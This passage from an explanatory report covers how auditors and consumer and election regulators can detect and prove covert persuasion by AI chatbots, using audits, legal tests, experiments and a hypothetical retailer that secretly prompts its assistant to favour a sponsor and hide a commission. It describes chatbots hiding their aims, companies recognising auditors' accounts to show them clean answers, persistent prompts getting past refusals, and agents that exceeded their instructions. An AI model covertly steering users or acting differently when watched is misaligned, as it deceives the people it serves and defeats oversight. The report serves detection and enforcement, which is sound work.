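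The test conversations have to vary as real ones do, because asking for the same recipe repeatedly would reveal nothing. If a message appears in none of n test conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. A test of 300 conversations could therefore miss a message that appears in 1% of conversations.

An unaltered assistant may also mention basic income, so a single mention doesn't prove tampering. If an unaltered assistant mentions it in 0.5% of conversations, an audit of 87 conversations has a 35% chance of finding at least one mention. If the auditor instead holds 300 conversations and flags an assistant only when basic income comes up in at least five of them, the chance of wrongly flagging the unaltered assistant falls to about 2%, while the chance of flagging the altered one is about 97%. The auditor can estimate the unaltered assistant's rate from the dated baseline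 or from comparable chatbots.

### A chatbot that looks balanced on average

The covert assistant argued against each user's own view. An audit that averaged its answers over all users could have missed this completely. Here is an invented example, in which +1 means an answer favours a tax and −1 means it opposes it:

| Simulated user | Unaltered assistant | Altered assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the tax | 0 | −1 |
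| Opposes the tax | 0 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

The average is zero in both columns, but the altered assistant's answers to opponents and supporters differ by two points. Auditors should therefore compare answers between profiles as well as averaging them. Testing only from a blank account would miss this difference, because the assistant would have no view to argue against.

Researchers at Princeton ran an audit of this kind just before the midterms. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted election questions to ChatGPT through each user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours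 the Republican side). The judges received all four answers in random order, with no indication of which were generated with memory on.

The repeated runs let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation:

Memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting

Suppose the two answers with memory score 0 and 0.5, and the two without it score −1 and −1.5. The four possible pairings of an answer with memory and one without differ by 1.5 on average. Answers within the same setting differ by 0.5, so memory accounts for the remaining 1.0. An auditor who compared only one answer from each setting would attribute the whole difference to memory.

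In the real data, the memory effect was 0.12 SD, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. The covert assistant did the opposite. This shift looks more like a chatbot accommodating its users than a company campaigning for one side. The true effect of personalisation may be larger, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The audit did not measure whether the slant changed anyone's vote.

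### The Dutch test of October 2025

Eight days before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. It had compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). According to Euronews (2025), the authority gave 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat and asked for advice.

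The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. The PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Parliament had 15 parties, so if the authority used equal numbers of profiles for each party, a perfect adviser would have put those two first in about 13% of cases.

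This was a strong test of slanted output because each profile had a right answer, so nobody had to judge whether a paragraph sounded left-wing. According to a Particle News summary, the chatbots hardly ever suggested some parties, including the centre-right CDA, even to voters whose views matched, and the authority attributed the bias to how the systems work rather than to deliberate manipulation. That is plausible, since a company trying to help one party would be unlikely to promote its main opponent as well. A chatbot with little information about Dutch politics might pick the best-known party on each side.

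In the election, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA both lost seats and the CDA gained 13. The chatbots' advice could still have had an effect, because the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA might have lost even more seats without it.

### Audits of the 2026 US midterms

Most of the midterm audits looked for errors rather than slant. The largest covered 63 battleground races. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, announced an analysis of 151,872 answers from seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a test of four chatbots by the company Forum AI, and Wilkins describes the Washington Post's review of 3,000 chatbot voter guides. Their headline figures vary widely, mostly because they measured different things:

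| Audit | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| IFPG, voting logistics | Inaccurate or outdated | 13.9% |
| IFPG, voting logistics | Errors that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Forum AI, elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
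| Washington Post | Failed to find the congressional district for an address | 48% |

The two studies that counted inaccurate or outdated answers to voters' practical questions found similar rates, 12% and 13.9%, even though they used different questions and mostly different chatbots. Such errors can cause someone to lose their vote. Meta's model, for example, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with changing or disputed rules, so the national error rate may be lower.

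When de la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots leading questions built on election myths, no chatbot endorsed the myth more than 4% of the time.

Whether chatbots recommend candidates depends on how persistently users ask. The Princeton judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. In NPR's test, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend anyone (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). After two or three prompts, including a claim that the user was in a hurry, four of them listed candidates for both a liberal and a conservative voter, but none did so for an independent.

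OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to elicit a particular response, which isn't how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about how often voters see such lists, but it doesn't answer the criticism that the refusals are easy to get around. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story, rightly notes that the test used few prompts and only New York races.

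Anthropic raised a different objection to the IFPG study, in which Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three. It said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of their work through an API. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the app and found them similar. An authority could avoid this argument by testing the app from the start.

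There are many audits, but their methods are still new. An MIT team that monitored chatbots during the midterms thought it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy, Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

### From a slanted answer to a hidden instruction

Even a slant that appears in hundreds of answers doesn't prove that anyone ordered it. It could come from the model's training data, the user's stored memories or the web pages the chatbot found. Campaigns and influence operations now write web pages for chatbots to repeat, so an outsider can create a slant without the knowledge of the company that runs the chatbot.

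Some patterns are stronger evidence of an instruction. The slant might begin abruptly on one day, appear in answers to unrelated questions, and vanish once journalists notice it. Grok's replies about South Africa in May 2025 showed all three signs, but the proof was xAI's admission that someone had changed the system prompt. Without such an admission, an authority needs the dated prompts, the record of who edited them, and the messages in which staff discussed the change.

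Velez and colleagues argue that outside audits could detect covert persuasion, because it must appear in what a chatbot says. Their figures support this for subjects that auditors think to test, but less well for subjects nobody is watching or instructions that apply only to certain users. A company could also try to recognise auditors' accounts and give them answers free of covert persuasion, which is a good reason to recruit real users, as the Princeton team did.

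Companies can see who is using their models and what those users ask for, which auditors can't. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims in those documents spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities to publish nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention.

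OpenAI's reports are good evidence that influence campaigns use chatbots as writing tools. They don't show how many such campaigns exist, because OpenAI can report only those it catches, and operators can switch to a model that runs on their own computers. A company's search for misuse by its customers also wouldn't reveal an instruction the company had written itself.

### What the law lets authorities demand

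The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators powers over "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services pose to elections, and regulators can require them to explain how their algorithms work. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study these risks.

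These powers apply most clearly to a chatbot that is part of a designated service, as Grok is part of X. They are harder to apply to a standalone chatbot, because lawmakers wrote the categories for services that spread users' posts or search the web. ChatGPT's search function resembles a search engine, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for it in the six months to September 2025. But even if a service has enough users, the duties don't begin until four months after the European Commission formally designates it, so an authority should check the Commission's current list before relying on these powers.

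The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since 10 October 2025, requires political adverts to carry a label naming the sponsor. Publishers must also disclose how much the sponsor paid and whether the advert targeted particular groups. The rules cover paid messages and those an organisation spreads through in-house activities, if they are likely and designed to influence a vote. A secret instruction to an AI system to promote one side in a referendum could arguably meet that definition, but a slant like the one the Dutch authority suspected would fall outside it because nobody designed it.

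More than half of US states regulate deepfakes in election campaigns, but those laws mainly concern fabricated images, audio and video rather than one-sided text. California's bot law comes closer to covering such text, because since 2019 it has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. This would cover AI accounts that pose as voters, but not an assistant that everyone knows is an AI, even if it hides its aim. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one on free-speech grounds and the other because it conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms.

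Rules about what a chatbot may say are easier to enforce than rules about intent, because a transcript can be enough to prove a breach. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), an automated incident summary, describes a test by the campaign group Ekō in which Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommended candidates, and says this violated Brazilian electoral law. But rules of this kind treat a chatbot that answers a voter's sincere question the same way as one that is secretly campaigning.

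### Labels, bias warnings and literacy training

An authority that can't prove who is behind a slant can still try to make voters harder to mislead. The best evidence suggests that one popular proposal, requiring labels on AI-generated political messages, doesn't make the messages less persuasive. In an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The effect didn't differ significantly whether the text was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled.

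In the study, 92% of participants said they believed the labels, so few can have missed them. A more likely explanation is that knowing a machine wrote an argument gives people no reason to reject it. The study collected its data in 2024 and used factual, logical messages on less polarising issues, so an AI label might matter more on an emotional advert or now that people have more experience of AI. Like "Sponsored" labels in shopping, the label also doesn't reveal what the persuader is trying to do.

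People resist a chatbot when they think it is biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison. An election authority should be careful with this finding because a warning about bias can be false. A politician who convinces supporters that every chatbot is biased against them may also make them ignore one that correctly tells them when to vote.

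A more neutral approach is to teach people what chatbots can do. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested a warning of a few sentences with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Participants then talked to an AI that tried to change their view of housing policy or one of 15 other political topics.

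The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1%, with a 95% interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. This matters for elections because an authority can issue a general warning without knowing whether any chatbot has a hidden aim.

The warning clearly helped, but "roughly one-half" is less certain than the interval suggests. The average reduction was 2.06 points out of 100, while views in the unwarned groups changed by an average of 8.42 points, which gives a reduction of about a quarter. This is only a rough check because the two averages weight the experiments differently, but it shows that the answer depends on how researchers combine the results. The 8.42 points may also include regression to the mean, in which case the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion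 than either one-half or a quarter.

On a 100-point scale, trust in generative AI fell 0.83 points more with the warning than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The interval for that difference runs from a fall 2.35 points larger to one 0.69 points smaller, so the warning is unlikely to cause a large loss of trust. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also makes people resist accurate corrections, which would be a drawback.

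Participants read the warning just before an AI tried to persuade them. A voter might see an authority's leaflet weeks before asking a chatbot about a candidate, and could well have forgotten it by then. Researchers could test whether the protection lasts by giving the warning to a random half of participants and waiting a month before the conversation. Companies could avoid the delay by showing the warning inside the chatbot whenever someone asks about an election, but a company secretly trying to persuade its users would have a strong incentive not to.

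## What consumer-protection regulators can prove

Votes are secret, but shops keep records of what their customers buy, and consumer-protection regulators can also demand a company's internal documents. Proving that a chatbot broke the law is harder, because shops are allowed to persuade their customers. Evidence that the chatbot changed what people bought isn't enough, so the regulator has to show that it did so in a way the law prohibits.

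### The American test for deception

The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the policy statement it adopted in 1983, deception has three elements:

- a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead people
- people who interpret it reasonably in the circumstances
- a misleading impression that is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they do or decide about a product

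The FTC can prove deception without showing that the company meant to mislead anyone or that most people would draw the wrong conclusion. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advert misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public.

A chatbot that promotes a sponsor's product usually implies, rather than states, that nobody paid for the recommendation, by sounding like an impartial adviser. When an implied claim isn't obvious, the FTC requires outside evidence that reasonable consumers would infer it, which an experiment can supply. Suppose researchers give a random half of shoppers the chatbot as it is and the other half a version that clearly discloses the payment, and afterwards 60% of the first group and 25% of the second believe that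 nobody paid. Leaving out the disclosure would then have given about 35% of shoppers a false belief.

In its policy on adverts that look like something else, the FTC (2016) said it judges an advert by the "net impression" it gives, which depends partly on its format. An advert that passes for independent advice can be deceptive even if every statement about the product is true, because people give more weight to advice they think is impartial.

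If a chatbot makes shoppers feel guilty without misleading them, the FTC could call this unfair. But it would have to prove that the practice caused substantial injury, that people couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits didn't outweigh it.

### The European and British tests

In the EU, the main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and likely to cause them to take a "transactional decision" that they would not have taken otherwise. A company can break this rule even if everything it says is true, by presenting facts deceptively, leaving out information people need or hiding its commercial intent. The directive also prohibits aggressive practices, such as pressure that significantly impairs someone's freedom of choice. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024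 contains a very similar test.

The EU's highest court ruled in 2013 that deciding to enter a shop counts as a transactional decision. A study that measures which product people click on can therefore be relevant even if nobody buys anything.

EU law defines the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. Judges apply this definition as a legal standard, so the average participant in an experiment doesn't automatically meet it. But in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss an experiment because its participants reasoned imperfectly.

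EU regulators can prove some practices unfair without evidence about consumers' decisions. The directive lists practices that are always unfair, including showing search results without clearly disclosing paid adverts or payments for a higher ranking. A regulator has to prove only the payment and the missing disclosure. Companies could argue that a chatbot's recommendation isn't a search result, although an assistant that finds products on request does much the same thing as a search page.

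### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out four conditions, all of which a regulator has to establish:

- someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have
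- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025), summarising the draft guidelines, concludes that a regulator doesn't have to prove anyone's intent, despite the word "purposefully", because it is enough that the system deploys such techniques. Another law firm, Freshfields, notes that the effects need only be likely or capable of occurring, judged objectively. The Commission also draws on consumer law to interpret "material distortion", so an experiment that helps to prove an unfair practice should help here too.

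Ordinary salesmanship remains legal. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the distortion has to go beyond "lawful persuasion", which the guidelines associate with transparency and respect for people's autonomy. A shopping assistant that hides its sponsor would probably not qualify as lawful persuasion.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to prove in most shopping cases. The guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and they treat its severity, scale and reversibility as relevant. Someone who picks a different seven-dollar e-book, and still wants it after learning about the promotion, has suffered little harm. Because the article also protects groups, a regulator could add up small losses across millions of customers, but that argument is largely untested.

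National market surveillance authorities that prove a violation can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

### Which elements an experiment can establish

Random assignment is unusually good evidence of what people would have done otherwise. It is much less informative about the other things a regulator may need to prove:

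| Element | What an experiment can show | What the regulator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The practice is likely to mislead | How many more people hold a false belief because of it | A judgement that their interpretation was reasonable |
| People would have decided otherwise | How much it changes their choices on average | Evidence that the chatbot customers used behaved the same way |
| The company meant to do it | Almost nothing | Instructions, contracts and staff messages |
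| The harm was significant | Extra spending, worse products or regret | A judgement that the loss was serious enough |

None of the three laws generally requires proof of intent, but intent can still affect the penalty. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. To get refunds in such a case, it may have to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An email telling staff to hide a commission would be far better evidence of this than any treatment effect.

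A regulator needs a control group that matches its accusation. In the e-book experiment, telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points. When the sponsorship was labelled, the share was only about 6 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. If a regulator accuses a company of concealing sponsorship, the comparison with the labelled chatbot is the relevant one, and the company could argue that the sponsorship was immaterial because disclosing it changed little. The 34-point increase would better support an accusation about the sales tactics, such as unfairly criticising the alternatives.

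The regulator could reasonably reply to the company that a label many people overlook doesn't show what they would do if they understood who was paying. When Salvi and colleagues told participants plainly about the promotion, some people in the persuasive chat gave up books they had kept.

### Why complaints miss covert steering

Regulators often choose their cases by counting complaints. This works for a shop that never delivers, because customers notice when nothing arrives. But customers deceived by an AI assistant have no reason to complain if they think it gave them good advice.

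Even complaints from users who become suspicious are a poor signal of deception. In the e-book experiment, 14.6% of people who used the subtle chatbot reported bias, compared with 11.7% of people who used an ordinary search page. If each system had a million users and 1% of the suspicious ones complained, the regulator would receive about 1,460 complaints about the chatbot and 1,170 about the search page. An honest search page with 25% more users would draw as many complaints as the chatbot, even though the chatbot had changed the choices of about 200,000 people.

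Better tips come from people who work for the company or do business with it. A manufacturer may notice that its sales through one shop have collapsed, a seller may receive an offer of better recommendations for a fee, and an employee may have read the chatbot's instructions.

### Test purchases, documents and product tests

In a test purchase, investigators pose as customers and record everything from the first question to the checkout. EU consumer authorities can do this under a cover identity. As in an election audit, investigators should repeat each request and vary the customer's profile, for example the age, budget or urgency.

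Test purchases show what the assistant recommends and how it describes the alternatives, but they can't show who paid. For that, regulators have to use their power to demand documents. The FTC does so with a civil investigative demand, which can require records, written answers and testimony. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the EU's national authorities have similar powers. A useful demand would cover:

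- every version of the system prompt, with dates and the names of the people who changed it
- contracts and payments that depend on recommendations or sales
- the data used to rank products
- instructions and rewards used in training, because a model can learn to favour profitable products without any mention of them in its prompt
- a sample of conversation logs linked to purchases
- the plans and results of all relevant product tests

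Investigators should finish their first round of test purchases before they contact the company, because it might change the chatbot once it knows about the investigation. When they do make contact, they should tell the company to preserve its records, since it may routinely delete logs.

The product tests may be the best evidence. Online companies often release a new feature to a random half of their customers and compare sales, which is the same design as a randomised experiment but with real purchases and far more people. The FTC used such evidence against Credit Karma, which shows people offers for credit cards and loans. In 2022 it alleged that Credit Karma had tested the phrase "pre-approved" against "excellent odds" and learned that more people clicked on "pre-approved". For many of these offers, almost a third of applicants were turned down. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million.

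A company's test can still mislead a regulator. If the control group used an older version that also steered people, the test understates the total effect. The company may also have run twenty tests and handed over only one. Regulators should ask for the full list of tests and the original assignment records, and have their own analysts recalculate the results.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a large retailer's AI assistant helps people choose washing machines. A manufacturer tells the regulator that its sales through the assistant fell sharply in September. A consumer group happens to have saved 100 conversations from June, and the assistant recommended Brand A first in 25 of them. When investigators repeat the same questions in October, it recommends Brand A first in 62. It now also warns people about noise and repairs when it describes rival machines.

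This change is too large to be chance, but Brand A could have cut its prices or the retailer could have switched to a new model. The regulator therefore demands documents, which include a contract that pays the retailer 8% of every Brand A sale made through the assistant from 1 September. On the same day, someone edited the system prompt to tell the assistant to lead with Brand A and not to mention the commission.

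The documents also reveal that the retailer tested the new prompt on a random half of 200,000 shoppers:

| Result | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Bought any washing machine | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Bought Brand A | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Average price paid | £430 | £442 |

The new prompt raised Brand A purchases by 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.8 to 4.2. From this, the regulator can estimate how many of Brand A's customers would not otherwise have bought it:

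Share of Brand A buyers who changed their decision = (9% − 5%) ÷ 9% = 44%

This assumes that the prompt put nobody off Brand A. The calculation can't identify which 44% changed their minds, so the regulator can't use it to compensate only those customers.

Shoppers with the new prompt also spent £240,000 more in total (20,000 × £12). The extra spending is a loss only if Brand A's machines were no better than the others, so the regulator has an independent laboratory compare them, and the laboratory finds no difference in quality.

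The retailer replies that people would have bought the same machines if they had known about the commission. The retailer's own test can't settle this, because neither group knew. So the regulator commissions an experiment with 3,000 people in a simulated shop. Everyone uses the new prompt, but a random half first read a clear statement about the commission. Of the people who don't see the statement, 45% choose Brand A, compared with 37% of those who do. The difference is 8 percentage points, with an interval from about 4.5 to 11.5, so hiding the commission did affect decisions, at least in the simulated shop.

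The regulator now has a strong case under consumer law in the US, the EU or the UK. The assistant sounded impartial, the retailer hid a payment, and some customers would have chosen differently if they had known about it. The case under the AI Act is much weaker, because an average loss of £12 is unlikely to count as significant harm. It would be stronger if the assistant had steered people in debt towards expensive loans.

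### Chatbot adverts and enforcement in late 2026

Microsoft has shown adverts in its assistant since 2023, Amazon began adding sponsored products to its shopping assistant in 2024, and ChatGPT now carries adverts too. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of adverts.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees adverts on the free and low-cost versions. Such analyses measure exposure. They can help a regulator find out whether a company targets vulnerable people, but they can't show whether an advertiser's payments change the answer above the advert.

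American investigators have mostly focused on other risks. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and make money from companion chatbots, with a focus on children. A year later it confirmed a broader investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported this after several companies had disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond human instructions. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes formal demands about those incidents rather than about advertising.

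As part of an investigation by a coalition of US states, New York subpoenaed OpenAI for records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). Those records could show whether adverts influenced ChatGPT's answers, though the subpoena isn't an accusation that they did.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a paper on AI agents in March 2026. Shadow AI Watch reports that the CMA expects businesses to follow the same consumer law whether a customer deals with an AI agent or a person, and holds them responsible even if another company built the agent. A business whose agent recommends or ranks products should disclose the agent's limitations, such as how much of the market it covers. The law firm Cripps says this guidance isn't legally binding but clearly shows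 how the CMA intends to enforce the law. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

The European Commission is in a weaker position because it coordinates national consumer authorities but can't enforce these consumer rules directly, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) explains. The Digital Services Act might give it another way to act, but the law firm Hogan Lovells describes how the act applies to AI agents as uncertain, and two Italian regulators already disagree about it. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the EU's official help desk for the AI Act considers the prohibition on manipulation potentially relevant to the design of agents, but that view falls well short of a case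 against one.

National regulators have applied ordinary consumer law to chatbots. In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed an investigation of the Chinese company DeepSeek after it promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can invent information. Investigators could check for a missing warning by looking at the screen, but proving that a chatbot covertly steers purchases would take much more work.

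### The EU's code of practice for AI models

The EU also tries to address manipulation before anyone builds a product. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the parts of the AI Act that cover large models. Developers of the most advanced models have to assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort what large populations, or people who make high-stakes decisions, believe or do. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

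Developers who sign must evaluate their models for these risks, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and report to the EU's AI Office. They could submit evidence such as Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the underlying rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code is of limited use to a consumer regulator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The code doesn't set a threshold in percentage points above which persuasion is unacceptable, so two developers could get the same result and reach different conclusions. It also focuses on what a model could do on a large scale, but the retailer in the washing-machine case could take a model that had passed every evaluation and make it deceptive with two sentences in the system prompt.

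### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, would make some of these cases easier to prove. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, while keeping the existing tests for misleading and aggressive practices. It would also explicitly count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. An experiment showing that a chatbot uses guilt to keep people talking could then be relevant even if those people never spend anything.

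The most important rule for AI assistants covers agents that can make purchases for their users. If the provider receives any payment for proposing a purchase, such as a commission, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the user to confirm the purchase. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), this would apply even if the user had told the agent to buy things without asking. An agent funded by subscriptions could still buy without confirmation.

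Breaking this rule would automatically count as an unfair practice. In the washing-machine case, if the assistant could place the order itself, the regulator would need only the contract and the missing disclosure, not the experiment. But the rule wouldn't cover an assistant that only recommends products, and it excludes financial services, where bad advice can be especially expensive. For other chatbots, regulators could use a broader ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate people. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas the Digital Services Act's similar ban covers only online platforms.

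The Commission would also gain the power to investigate some large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, which would apply a year after it enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a timetable under which the text would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

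A rule that is easy to enforce may still do little for buyers. In the e-book experiment, few participants changed their decisions after learning about the promotion. People may reconsider more often when they are spending their own money on something expensive, and the Commission could test this before the text is final. Researchers would give all participants the same commission-earning agent, require disclosure and confirmation for a random half, and compare what the two groups buy and how much they pay.
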